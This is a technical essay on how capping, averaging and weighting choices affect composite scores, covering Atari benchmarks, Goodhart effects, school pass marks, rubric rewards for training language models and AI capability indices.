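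A higher cap distinguishes between more agents, but also lets a high score in one game make up for more weakness in others. In the four-game example, with a cap of 2, the specialist scores 0.875 and the all-rounder stays at 1.05. The specialist takes the lead once the cap exceeds 2.7.

Capping a score doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can learn to watch the paddle instead of the ball. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested for such shortcuts by altering the games, mostly in ways that made them easier. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. Every type of agent they tested did significantly worse across the altered games. They did not test Agent57, but the result is a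 reason to doubt that an agent with a human-level score has learned what a human player has.

### Capping before or after averaging

The capped Atari score applies the ceiling to each game and then takes the average. Doing it the other way round gives a different answer. The specialist's plain mean is 2.875, and capping that gives 1, a perfect score, instead of 0.625. For any set of scores,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(x_i, c) \;\leq\; \min\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i,\; c\right)$$

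The left side can't exceed the average of the $x_i$, and it can't exceed $c$ either. The two sides differ when some scores are above $c$ and others are below it, which is exactly when an excellent result could compensate for a poor one.

The help-desk company faces this choice too. Suppose half of an assistant's replies take one second and half take ten. If the company scores each reply separately, the fast ones get 100 and the slow ones get 20, for an average of 60. If it averages the uncapped scores first, it gets $(200 + 20)/2 = 110$, which the cap reduces to 100. If it averages the response times, it gets 5.5 seconds and a score of 36. Scoring each reply separately seems closest to the target, because a customer who waits ten seconds gains nothing from somebody else's one-second reply.

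Researchers also choose whether to average repeated runs of one agent before or after capping the scores. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues averaged six runs of Agent57 on each game before reporting its score. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) uses the optimality gap, which compares individual runs with a minimum threshold, on the assumption that improvements beyond it are unimportant. With a cap of 1, an agent that scores 2 in half its runs and 0 in the rest gets 1 if the researcher averages first and 0.5 if the researcher caps first.

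However, capping before averaging can make the score too low when measurements are noisy. Suppose the cap and a system's true score are both 1, and measurement error makes the score 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability. Capping each measurement and then averaging gives 0.9, because the cap removes the errors that raise the score but keeps those that lower it. So it makes sense to average repeated measurements of the same thing before capping, and to cap before averaging over things that shouldn't compensate for each other. Runs of an agent can be either. If they differ because the agent is unreliable, the bad runs are real failures and the cap should come first.

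### When a cap on the proxy helps

Atari caps limit compensation between games. A cap can also protect against a proxy that becomes misleading at high values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse this with the model

$$M = G + \xi$$

where $\xi$ is the discrepancy between the measure $M$ and the goal $G$. They ask what happens to the expected goal as someone selects an ever smaller fraction of candidates with the highest $M$.

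With normal errors, the expected goal keeps rising as selection gets stronger. If the goal has a limited range and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, the expected goal rises to a plateau. With a power-law discrepancy, which produces extreme values much more often, the expected goal rises, then falls sharply, and eventually returns to its value without selection.

The reason for the fall is that a poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to clear a high bar. Under a power law, errors that exceed a large value tend to exceed it by a large margin. If the power law has exponent $\beta$, then for a high bar $m$ the expected measure of a successful candidate with goal $g$ is

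$$m + \frac{m - g}{\beta - 2}$$

This decreases as $g$ increases, so among the candidates that clear the bar, the worse ones tend to have the higher scores.

A small example shows how a cap can help. Suppose the company tests 1,000 assistants whose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The test is accurate except that one time in a hundred it malfunctions and adds a random bonus of between 100 and 1,000 points. About ten assistants get a bonus, and the top scorer will usually be the one with the largest bonus, so its expected quality is only slightly above 50. Now suppose the company caps the score at 95 and picks at random among the assistants that reach it. About 50 assistants reach the cap on merit, with an average quality of 97.5, along with the ten that got a bonus, whose average quality is 50. The expected quality of the pick is about 90.

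When errors are normally distributed, a cap makes the chosen assistant worse on average. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates, the top scorer was about 11 points better than the average assistant. If the company caps the score at 10 points above the mean and picks at random among those that reach it, the advantage falls to under 7 points. A cap also discards useful information when the goal has a heavier tail than the errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in that case, if both follow power laws, the measure becomes an excellent guide to the goal at the very top of its range, where the cap applies.

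These results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, which is doubtful if, for example, poor assistants are the ones that exploit the graders. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that without independence the outcome can be arbitrarily bad, even if the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. The outcome depends on whether extreme discrepancies are most common among the worst candidates. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), a follow-up that drops the independence assumption, gives a case in which a lighter tail on the discrepancy makes the goal collapse faster. So a designer can't choose a ceiling just by checking how heavy the tail is.

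A more practical approach is to have people judge a sample of systems at each score level and look for the point where higher scores stop meaning better results. Even a well-placed cap on one dimension of a composite shifts optimisation pressure to the others. In the help-desk score, capping length would push developers towards accuracy and speed, which are better proxies for what customers want, but capping speed would push them towards length.

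### How schools responded to a pass mark

With a pass mark, a school's score rises only when a pupil crosses the mark. Suppose a school has three pupils, who score 30, 58 and 90, and enough teaching time to raise one pupil's score by 5 points. The table shows how much the school's score would rise under three rules, with the threshold at 60.

| Pupil who gets the help | Plain average | Average with a cap at 60 | Percentage who pass |
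|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 30 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Scores 58 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 33.3 |
| Scores 90 | 1.67 | 0 | 0 |

The cap favours the weakest pupil, and the pass mark favours the one just below the line.

In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied Chicago's public schools after two reforms that judged schools by how many pupils reached a proficiency standard. The reforms were a district programme from 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind law, which took effect there in 2002. After both, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the least academically advantaged. We would expect this if teachers concentrated on pupils who could plausibly pass. Test scores don't show directly how teachers spent their time, and the weakest pupils may simply be harder to help. However, the standards differed in strictness between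 grades and years, so the evidence comes from more than one pass mark.

A help-desk developer would have a similar incentive if the company replaced its capped speed score with a pass mark at two seconds. Cutting an assistant's response time from eight seconds to four earns 6.25 points under the capped score but none under the pass mark, so a developer who can't reach two seconds might as well ignore speed and have the assistant write longer answers.

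## Overlapping and fully met criteria in rubric scores for language models

A rubric scores a language model's answer on many criteria, and the answer earns the full weight of each criterion it meets and nothing for the others. Developers use rubrics to compare finished models and train new ones on tasks without a single correct answer, such as giving advice or writing a story.

### From criteria to a reward

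Suppose a customer asks the help-desk assistant how to get a refund. An expert or a language model first writes criteria for that question, for example that the answer states the correct deadline. A judge model then reads the question, the answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. Finally, a program adds up the results:

$$R(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, g_k(y)$$

Here $g_k(y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. To compare two answers, the developer picks the one with the higher $R$. In training, $R$ is the reward.

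The help-desk company wrote its four dimensions once, but each question usually has its own rubric. A training run on 4,000 questions with 20 criteria each needs 80,000 criteria, which is too many to check for overlap by hand.

Fu and colleagues include a rubric that their method generated for a request to analyse the strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. It has nine criteria worth 25 points in total. One gives 3 points for acknowledging that covering every company is impractical, and another gives 3 points for acknowledging that the request is too broad or infeasible. A single sentence in the answer can therefore earn 6 of the 25 points. Two more criteria, worth 5 points together, are both about avoiding overgeneralisation.

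This double-counting may not be a mistake. If a request is impossible, saying so is probably the most important part of a good answer, so 24% of the points seems reasonable. In the earlier example from *Not All Criteria Matter*, three overlapping criteria did cause harm, because they favoured the less informative answer. A method that only checks for overlap can't distinguish these cases, because they differ in how much the repeated property matters for the question.

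### Refined criteria and refined weights

In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove overlapping and too easily met criteria from rubrics written by a language model. Their method starts with a question and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model proposes criteria, and if more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.

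Two filters then screen the proposed criteria. The first drops any criterion that favours answers from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over answers from GPT-4o. The second uses a language model to drop criteria that largely repeat existing ones. The loop stops once the filters have rejected 15 proposals. By then, the average rubric has grown from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

Shen and colleagues compared three ways of weighting the refined criteria: equal weights, weights assigned by a language model, and correlation-aware weights, which are calculated so that strongly correlated criteria don't dominate. They tested the resulting judges on 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to hard questions from JudgeBench, with one correct answer in each pair, and on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has 10,200 answer pairs with human preferences. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge picked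 the better answer.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Refined, model-assigned weights | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
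| Refined, correlation-aware weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

GPT-4o did worse on JudgeBench with a rubric written from the question alone than with no rubric, and worse than a coin toss. Shen and colleagues attribute this to generic criteria that add noise or distract the judge. Ties might also contribute, because a wrong but well-written answer and the right one can both meet every generic criterion and get the same score.

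For GPT-4o on JudgeBench, most of the improvement came from better criteria. Refined criteria with equal weights added 14.4 points over no rubric, and the correlation-aware weights added another 3.3. The weights contributed a larger share of the gain elsewhere. With Llama as the judge, they contributed half of the gain over no rubric on JudgeBench (3.7 of 7.4 points) and more than half on PPE (2.7 of 4.0). Compared with rubrics written from the question alone, however, better criteria accounted for most of the gain for both judges on both benchmarks.

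JudgeBench is small, so 3.3 points is about 12 pairs, and the 0.9-point difference between model-assigned and correlation-aware weights is about three pairs. The evidence for correlation-aware weights is stronger on PPE, where GPT-4o judged about 250 more pairs correctly with them than with equal weights.

The choice of sample answers mattered more than the choice of weights. When all the samples came from GPT-4o, refined criteria with equal weights reached 57.4% on JudgeBench, barely above the 55.6% without a rubric. Correlation-aware weights raised this to 62.3%. Shen and colleagues think the rubric writer benefits from seeing different styles of reasoning. It may also benefit from seeing correct answers that GPT-4o couldn't have produced. If so, part of the headline gain comes from Gemini's knowledge and has little to do with how the rubric is built.

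If the stronger model writes longer answers, one of the filters could delete a criterion for conciseness from the help-desk company's rubric, even though that criterion would have discouraged padding. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that people may sometimes prefer the weaker model's caution or brevity, and they recommend switching the filter off in such cases.

They also trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 4,000 real user questions. Qwen3-4B's reward rose by 150–160% with refined criteria and correlation-aware weights, compared with 10–20% with the simpler rubrics. But each method measures reward with its own rubrics, so these percentages mostly reflect how much room each rubric left for improvement. On BiGGen Bench, a separate test of several capabilities, Qwen3-4B scored 77.9% before training, 81.3% after training with equal weights and 82.8% after training with correlation-aware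 weights. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.0%, 68.6% and 71.1%, respectively.

The same test shows that a total score can stay nearly level while one of its components falls. Training Llama 3.1 8B with unrefined rubrics left its overall BiGGen score almost unchanged, at 66.9%, but its safety score fell from 70.1% to 61.0%. Gains in areas such as instruction following and planning offset the drop. With refined criteria and correlation-aware weights, the safety score was 70.9%.

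### Correlation or importance

Shen and colleagues changed the criteria and the weights together, so their main comparison mixes the two effects. *Not All Criteria Matter* isolates the effect of the weights by giving every method the same criteria and judgements. It also proposes weights based on importance. A language model compares the criteria two at a time, in both orders, and judges which should carry the larger penalty if an answer fails it. A criterion that wins more comparisons gets more weight. If the comparisons contradict each other too much (A over B, B over C, C over A), the model reviews them once.

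The table gives the share of answer pairs in which each method preferred the right answer, in per cent.

| Weights | RubricBench | ResearchQA | JudgeBench | RM-Bench (chat) | RewardBench (hard chat) | RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 77.1 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 74.0 | 80.5 | 72.0 |
| Model-assigned in one go | 77.8 | 58.9 | 77.0 | 73.1 | 80.2 | 72.3 |
| Correlation-aware | 78.0 | 61.0 | 77.2 | 76.0 | 81.5 | 74.4 |
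| Importance, without the review | 79.0 | 60.7 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 80.4 | 75.2 |
| Importance | 79.5 | 61.2 | 78.3 | 76.9 | 81.8 | 76.2 |

Correlation-aware weights beat equal weights on all six benchmarks, by 0.9 to 2.7 points. Double-counting therefore seems to hurt ordinary rubrics slightly. But the method also reduces the weight of criteria that correlate only because good answers meet both, so the gain doesn't prove that the correlated criteria were redundant.

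Importance weights gained more, 1.3 to 4.2 points over equal weights. However, the instructions for the comparisons require the model to treat a duplicate as less important than a specific, unique requirement, so the importance weights also correct for some overlap. The results therefore don't fully separate the effect of importance from that of correlation.

A more serious reason for caution about the size of these gains is that the paper's experiments use settings for the importance method that were selected separately for each benchmark, which tends to make a method look better than it is. The settings control how much more weight the winner of a comparison gets and how much contradiction triggers a review. In a check on four of the benchmarks, the importance weights still beat the correlation-aware ones on average at every tested weight ratio of 2 or more. Without the review, they fell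 behind on three of the six benchmarks. It seems fairly safe to say that either method beats equal weights, but it is less clear which of the two is better.

The importance weights also take a lot of computation. GPT-4.1 processed between about 40,000 and 186,000 input tokens per question to make the comparisons, depending on the benchmark, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of criteria. The developer computes the weights only once per question, however many answers they then grade with the rubric.

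### Weights and length in training

*Not All Criteria Matter* also reports training three models with each set of weights. One of the tests afterwards was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares each answer with a reference answer. Judge models tend to favour longer answers, so the benchmark gives a length-controlled win rate as well as the plain one. The table shows how many percentage points each rate rose through training, with the plain rate first.

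| Weights used in training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.3 / 2.4 | 12.5 / 3.8 | 2.5 / 1.6 |
| Correlation-aware | 7.1 / 3.7 | 13.8 / 6.4 | 5.0 / 3.7 |
| Importance | 9.0 / 6.8 | 15.0 / 7.6 | 5.1 / 4.3 |

In all nine cases, the length-controlled gain is smaller than the plain one. For the 7B model trained with equal weights, controlling for length removes 70% of the gain. This fits the help-desk example and the earlier finding that answers grew longer when most of a rubric's weight rewarded inclusion.

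Better weights seem to reduce the problem. For all three models, a larger share of the gain remains after controlling for length with importance weights than with equal weights. With correlation-aware weights, the share is larger for two models and about the same for the third. We'd expect this if overlapping criteria were part of the reason for the extra length. But the evidence is indirect, because win rates don't measure answer length. The paper also reports only one score per setting, with no spread across repeated runs.

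Results on other tests were less consistent. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, the 7B model won 56.2% of comparisons after training with equal weights, 55.5% with correlation-aware weights, and 59.8% with importance weights. GPT-4.1 assigned the importance weights and also judged all these tests, so a model trained with those weights may have partly learned GPT-4.1's preferences.

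### Leaving near-duplicates in

Fu and colleagues remove only exact duplicates from their five-role rubrics, so the rubrics presumably contain many near-duplicates, like the two criteria about the scope of the NASDAQ request. Even so, they outperformed the best rubric written in a single role. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, they reached 74.8% against 67.8% on JudgeBench, and 74.5% against 64.4% on RewardBench 2.

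A longer list of criteria might help regardless of the roles, so Fu and colleagues also pooled the rubrics from five single-role runs. With a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, the pooled rubrics scored 43.9% on RewardBench 2, compared with 40.3% for a single run and 51.2% for the five roles. On JudgeBench, they scored 45.1%, compared with 40.9% for a single run and 55.1% for the five roles.

Most of the gain therefore came from having different criteria. But pooling rubrics from five runs of the same prompt also raised accuracy, even though their criteria should overlap a lot. One explanation is that repeated measurement reduces noise. Another is that a longer list of criteria makes ties less likely, and RewardBench 2 counts a judgement as correct only if the right answers score strictly higher than the wrong ones.

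These results are consistent with the ones for correlation-aware weights. Adding a near-duplicate can help if the alternative is a short, coarse rubric, and reducing the weight of near-duplicates can help once they are in the rubric. Near-duplicates can still be unsafe in training, where a model can learn to produce whatever satisfies several criteria at once. Fu and colleagues trained a model on their rubrics, and it scored 63.7% on BiGGen Bench, against 62.0% with the best single-role rubrics. They didn't test whether merging near-duplicates would have changed that result.

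### Criteria that every answer meets

Many training methods compare answers only within a group. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to one question, and each answer gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages it:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

$\bar{R}$ is the mean reward in the group, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose the rubric for the refund question has three criteria of weight 1, and the assistant writes four answers.

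| Answer | Correct deadline | Where to apply | No private data | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 3 | 1.41 |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | no | no | yes | 1 | −1.41 |

All four answers meet the criterion of keeping the customer's data private. If the company deletes that criterion, every reward falls by 1. If it raises the criterion's weight to 10, the rewards become 12, 11, 11 and 10. Neither change alters the advantages, so the criterion has no effect on training at this point, whatever its weight. A criterion that all four answers fail would have no effect either.

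In some versions of the method, a fully met criterion also weakens the others. Shen and colleagues used one that doesn't divide by $\sigma_R$. In that version, if the weights sum to 1, the best answer in the table is 0.33 above the mean with all three criteria and 0.5 above it without the privacy criterion.

None of this matters as long as the assistant keeps protecting private data. But if training on the other criteria makes it reveal account details in one answer out of a hundred, about 96% of groups of four ($0.99^4$) will contain no such answer and so give no correction. When a group does contain a violation, that answer loses a point relative to the rest, and the criterion provides a training signal again. Deleting the criterion because it looks useless would therefore be a mistake, but the company also shouldn't count on it to prevent rare failures.

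Fully met criteria make double-counting worse, as the cap on speed did. If three of a rubric's 20 equally weighted criteria reward thoroughness, those three have 15% of the nominal weight. But if every sampled answer meets 12 of the other criteria, only eight still distinguish the answers, and the three for thoroughness make up 37.5% of those eight.

A developer can avoid much of the problem of fully met criteria by choosing harder questions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models that answer questions about images. Before training, they had the model answer each question eight times and kept the question only if at least one answer got no credit on an essential criterion. This left 9,551 of 38,870 questions (25%) in one dataset and lowered the average starting reward from 0.82 to 0.42. In a harder dataset, 60% of the questions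 remained. The filter removes questions that are too easy, but it keeps those on which all eight answers fail completely, which also give no signal at the start of training.

Shen and colleagues' method keeps the question and splits the easy criterion. This restores the signal but can create overlap. Suppose six of eight sample answers meet the criterion "explains how to get a refund", so the model replaces it with three: the deadline, where to apply, and how long payment takes. The criterion "warns that a refund cancels the warranty" stays whole because only one answer meets it. With equal weights, the refund procedure, which most answers already covered reasonably well, now counts three times as much as the warning.

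Shen and colleagues recognise that too much splitting can count one dimension twice, and they rely on the overlap filter and the stopping rule to limit this. Their results suggest that the weights matter too. When they let the loop run until the filters had rejected 20 proposals, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights, but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with correlation-aware weights. We'd expect this pattern if the later criteria mostly repeated earlier ones. However, accuracy with equal weights also fell and rose again at lower stopping points, so some of the difference is probably noise.

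### Narrow ranges and unequal gains

Criteria can give partial credit. For example, a program can grade how closely a transcription matches the text in an image. But the scores may then bunch near the top. Yu and colleagues point out that an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9, so the difference between them has little effect on the total.

They stretch the scores within each group:

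$$\tilde{s}_i = \ell + (u - \ell)\,\frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

The lower end $\ell$ is 0.5 if every score in the group reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The upper end $u$ is 1 if any score exceeds the threshold, and 0.5 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.91 become 1, 0.875, 0.75 and 0.5. These limits prevent the best answer in a group from being raised to 1 when every answer failed. If all the scores are identical, every answer gets the same value.

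Stretching also magnifies differences that don't matter. Scores of 0.991 and 0.990 would become 1 and 0.5 if they were the highest and lowest in the group. After stretching, Yu and colleagues set the whole reward to zero if an answer gets only partial credit on two or more essential criteria. An answer can therefore get zero reward for being very slightly behind the best one on two essential criteria.

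Models trained with the framework averaged between 77.7% and 78.2% across 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4% to 77.4% for training that only checks the final answer. The framework changes much more than how scores are scaled, so we can't tell from this comparison whether stretching the scores helped.

Judge models produce a related problem when they give a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, score each criterion by

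$$D = \log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge assigns to each reply. They define a criterion's gain as the average $D$ for answers that truly meet it minus the average for answers that don't. If judges were equally decisive about everything, all gains would be equal. With Mistral 7B as the judge, the gains had a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of about 9, so equal nominal weights gave the criteria quite unequal influence.

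Suppose a rubric has one criterion with a gain of 20 and two with gains of 5. An answer that meets only the first criterion gets 20 points more than one that meets none, while an answer that meets only the other two gets 10 more. The answer that meets fewer criteria scores higher because the judge is more confident about the criterion it meets.

Fan and colleagues tried the obvious correction, dividing each criterion's scores by its gain, and the reward ranked answers less accurately. They calculated the gains from the true labels. For Mistral 7B on the PointRubric dataset, the share of answer groups that the reward put entirely in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. For Qwen3.6-27B, a stronger judge, on a dataset with six answers per question, it fell from 37.0% to 22.0%.

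Dividing by a small gain magnifies noise. If the judge's scores have a random error of 4 points on every criterion, dividing leaves an error of 0.2 on the criterion with a gain of 20 and 0.8 on those with a gain of 5. A criterion whose gain is only 5 because the judge is indecisive then contributes as much signal as the one with a gain of 20, but four times as much error. Stretching narrow scores within a group can magnify noise in the same way. It seems reasonable when a program measures the differences exactly, but risky when they come from a judge's uncertainty.

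Converting the scores to yes or no removes the unequal confidence but creates ties, and Mistral 7B then ordered only 31.4% of the PointRubric groups correctly. Using the judge's probability of "Yes" avoids exact ties, but 94% of those probabilities were above 0.98 or below 0.02, so they carry little more information than a yes or no.

A cap worked better. Fan and colleagues divide all the scores in a group into a low and a high cluster and clip every score to the range between the two clusters' medians. This raised the share of correctly ordered groups from 75.3% to 77.2% in the Mistral case and from 37.0% to 42.1% in the Qwen case. Capping only the high scores worked almost as well, correctly ordering 1,004 of 1,964 groups, against 1,007 with limits at both ends. A judge's extreme confidence on one criterion evidently shouldn't decide the ranking, so here a cap protects against a proxy that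 misleads at high values.

The level of the cap matters, as it did for Atari. When Fan and colleagues halved the width of the range, Mistral's figure on PointRubric dropped to 49.4%. They also trained Mistral 7B three times with each kind of reward. Its average score on WritingBench, a separate writing test, was 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on the raw scores and 52.2 after training on the clipped ones. This effect is much larger than the ranking results would suggest, and it held in all three runs.

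In these ranking tests, the correct order ranks answers by how many criteria they truly meet. Three overlapping criteria count three times there too, so the tests show how to handle a judge's uneven confidence but can't detect double-counting.

### Negative points and a floor at zero

Some rubrics subtract points for harmful content. HealthBench, a medical benchmark of 5,000 conversations, uses criteria that physicians wrote and weighted by importance. An answer's score is the points it earned divided by the points available, and penalties can make the score negative.

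Shen and colleagues state that a negative criterion can always become a positive one. For example, a rubric can award 10 points for not recommending a dangerous dose instead of deducting 10 for recommending one. This keeps the order of the answers to any one question but changes their scores. An answer that earns 8 of 20 points for useful content but recommends the dangerous dose scores −2 out of 20 with the deduction and 8 out of 30 with the award.

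| Answer | With a penalty of 10 | With 10 points for avoiding the dose |
|---|---|---|
| 8 useful points, dangerous dose | −10% | 27% |
| 8 useful points, no dangerous dose | 40% | 60% |
| Blank | 0% | 33% |

The positive version narrows the gap between the safe and the dangerous answer from 50 points to 33, so the dangerous dose lowers an average over many questions by less. It also gives a blank answer a third of the marks. The NASDAQ rubric has four criteria that an answer meets by avoiding something, worth 11 of its 25 points, so a blank answer to that question would score 44%. Most ordinary answers will probably meet such criteria too, in which case the criteria have no effect within a group.

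Shen and colleagues average HealthBench scores over all conversations and then clip the average to between 0 and 100, as the benchmark recommends, so that rare heavy penalties don't distort the overall score. As with caps, the order of these steps matters. If a model scores 60, 40 and −70 on three conversations, its average is 10. Raising the −70 to 0 before averaging would give 33 and hide most of the harm.

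The floor does hide differences between models whose averages are negative, because they all score zero. Fu and colleagues write that many models scored zero on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations from the benchmark. Some of those zeros are presumably negative averages, and a developer who improves a model's average from −20 to −5 would see no change in its score.

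## Overlapping and saturated benchmarks in AI capability indices

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and a capability index combines several benchmarks into one number per model. Each benchmark is one dimension of the index, and it may overlap with others or have scores close to the maximum. The harm this does depends on how the index combines its benchmarks, and two well-known indices do so in very different ways.

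### A weighted average and a fitted curve

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, publishes an Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1, from November 2026, describes the index as a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | 15% |
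| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work through a command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual accuracy (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%) | 15% |
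| | HLE-Diamond | Hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

Two of these benchmarks require the model to use a command line. They are in different categories but together account for 25% of the weight, so command-line skill may count for more than the category weights suggest.

One component has an explicit cap. AA-Briefcase produces Elo ratings, which, as in chess, depend on how often a model beats others in head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis converts the rating with the formula

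$$\mathrm{clamp}\left(\frac{\mathrm{Elo} - 500}{2000}\right)$$

If the clamp runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, a rating of 500 scores zero and a rating of 2,500 gets the maximum score. Between those limits, 100 Elo points add 0.75 points to the index. Artificial Analysis says it may change the limits as models improve, so that the component still distinguishes between them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. No one sets their weights by hand. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

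$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, which is its ECI. $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 150 should score 72%. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

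The curve flattens near a benchmark's ceiling. One more point of capability raises the expected score $p$ by about $\alpha_b\,p(1-p)$. On ARC-AGI, that is 5.3 percentage points for a model that scores 50%, but only 1.0 for one that scores 95%. Epoch's formula also assumes less noise near the ceiling, but between those two scores the noise shrinks by 56% while the gain shrinks by 81%. A nearly solved benchmark therefore provides less information about capability, and the estimate depends more on harder benchmarks. Epoch clips every score to between 0.001 and 0.999, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

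Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* calls the index "saturation-proof" because it links easy benchmarks to harder ones. This is an advantage over a fixed weighted average, but it works only as long as somebody supplies harder benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems included in Epoch's data. A model that scored above 90% on every benchmark would fail the four-score rule and have no ECI.

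The fitted curve gives less protection against overlap. Once the formula has accounted for capability, it treats each score as independent evidence. If Epoch AI added five similar coding benchmarks, a model unusually good at coding would get a higher ECI, and the uncertainty around it would shrink as if five unrelated tests had agreed. Epoch tries to guard against this by keeping its choice of benchmarks diverse.

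### How much benchmarks overlap

Researchers usually measure overlap with principal component analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. If $k$ benchmarks all correlate with each other at $r$, its share of the variation is

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$$

With five benchmarks, the share is 20% if they are uncorrelated, 60% at $r = 0.5$ and 92% at $r = 0.9$.

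An early study by Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that one general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites that figure and reports 90% for a smaller set of models and benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to data from Artificial Analysis. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covers cybersecurity tests.

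| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Share of the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | 76% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | 95% |

The two highest shares of variation explained by the first component come from the two smallest samples, one of which covers a single field. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis of the data behind the ECI, the first component explains only about half of the variation. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses the largest set of benchmarks, with 133 benchmarks and 84 models. Two components gave the best predictions of missing scores, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with the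 first.

Sha and Zhao convert this kind of result into an effective number of dimensions,

$$\mathrm{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variation that component $i$ captures. ED is 1 if one component captures everything, and $k$ if $k$ components share it equally. The six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard have an ED of 1.7. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, correlate at 0.96, so an equal-weight average gives a third of its weight to what is nearly the same ranking. The number of categories inside a benchmark can mislead too. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can call software functions, has 20 categories but an ED of 1.5.

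#### The choice of models affects the correlation

Correlations between benchmarks depend on which models researchers compare. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warned that benchmarks whose results span many years will correlate more. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on nearly any test, so two tests can correlate even if they measure different skills.

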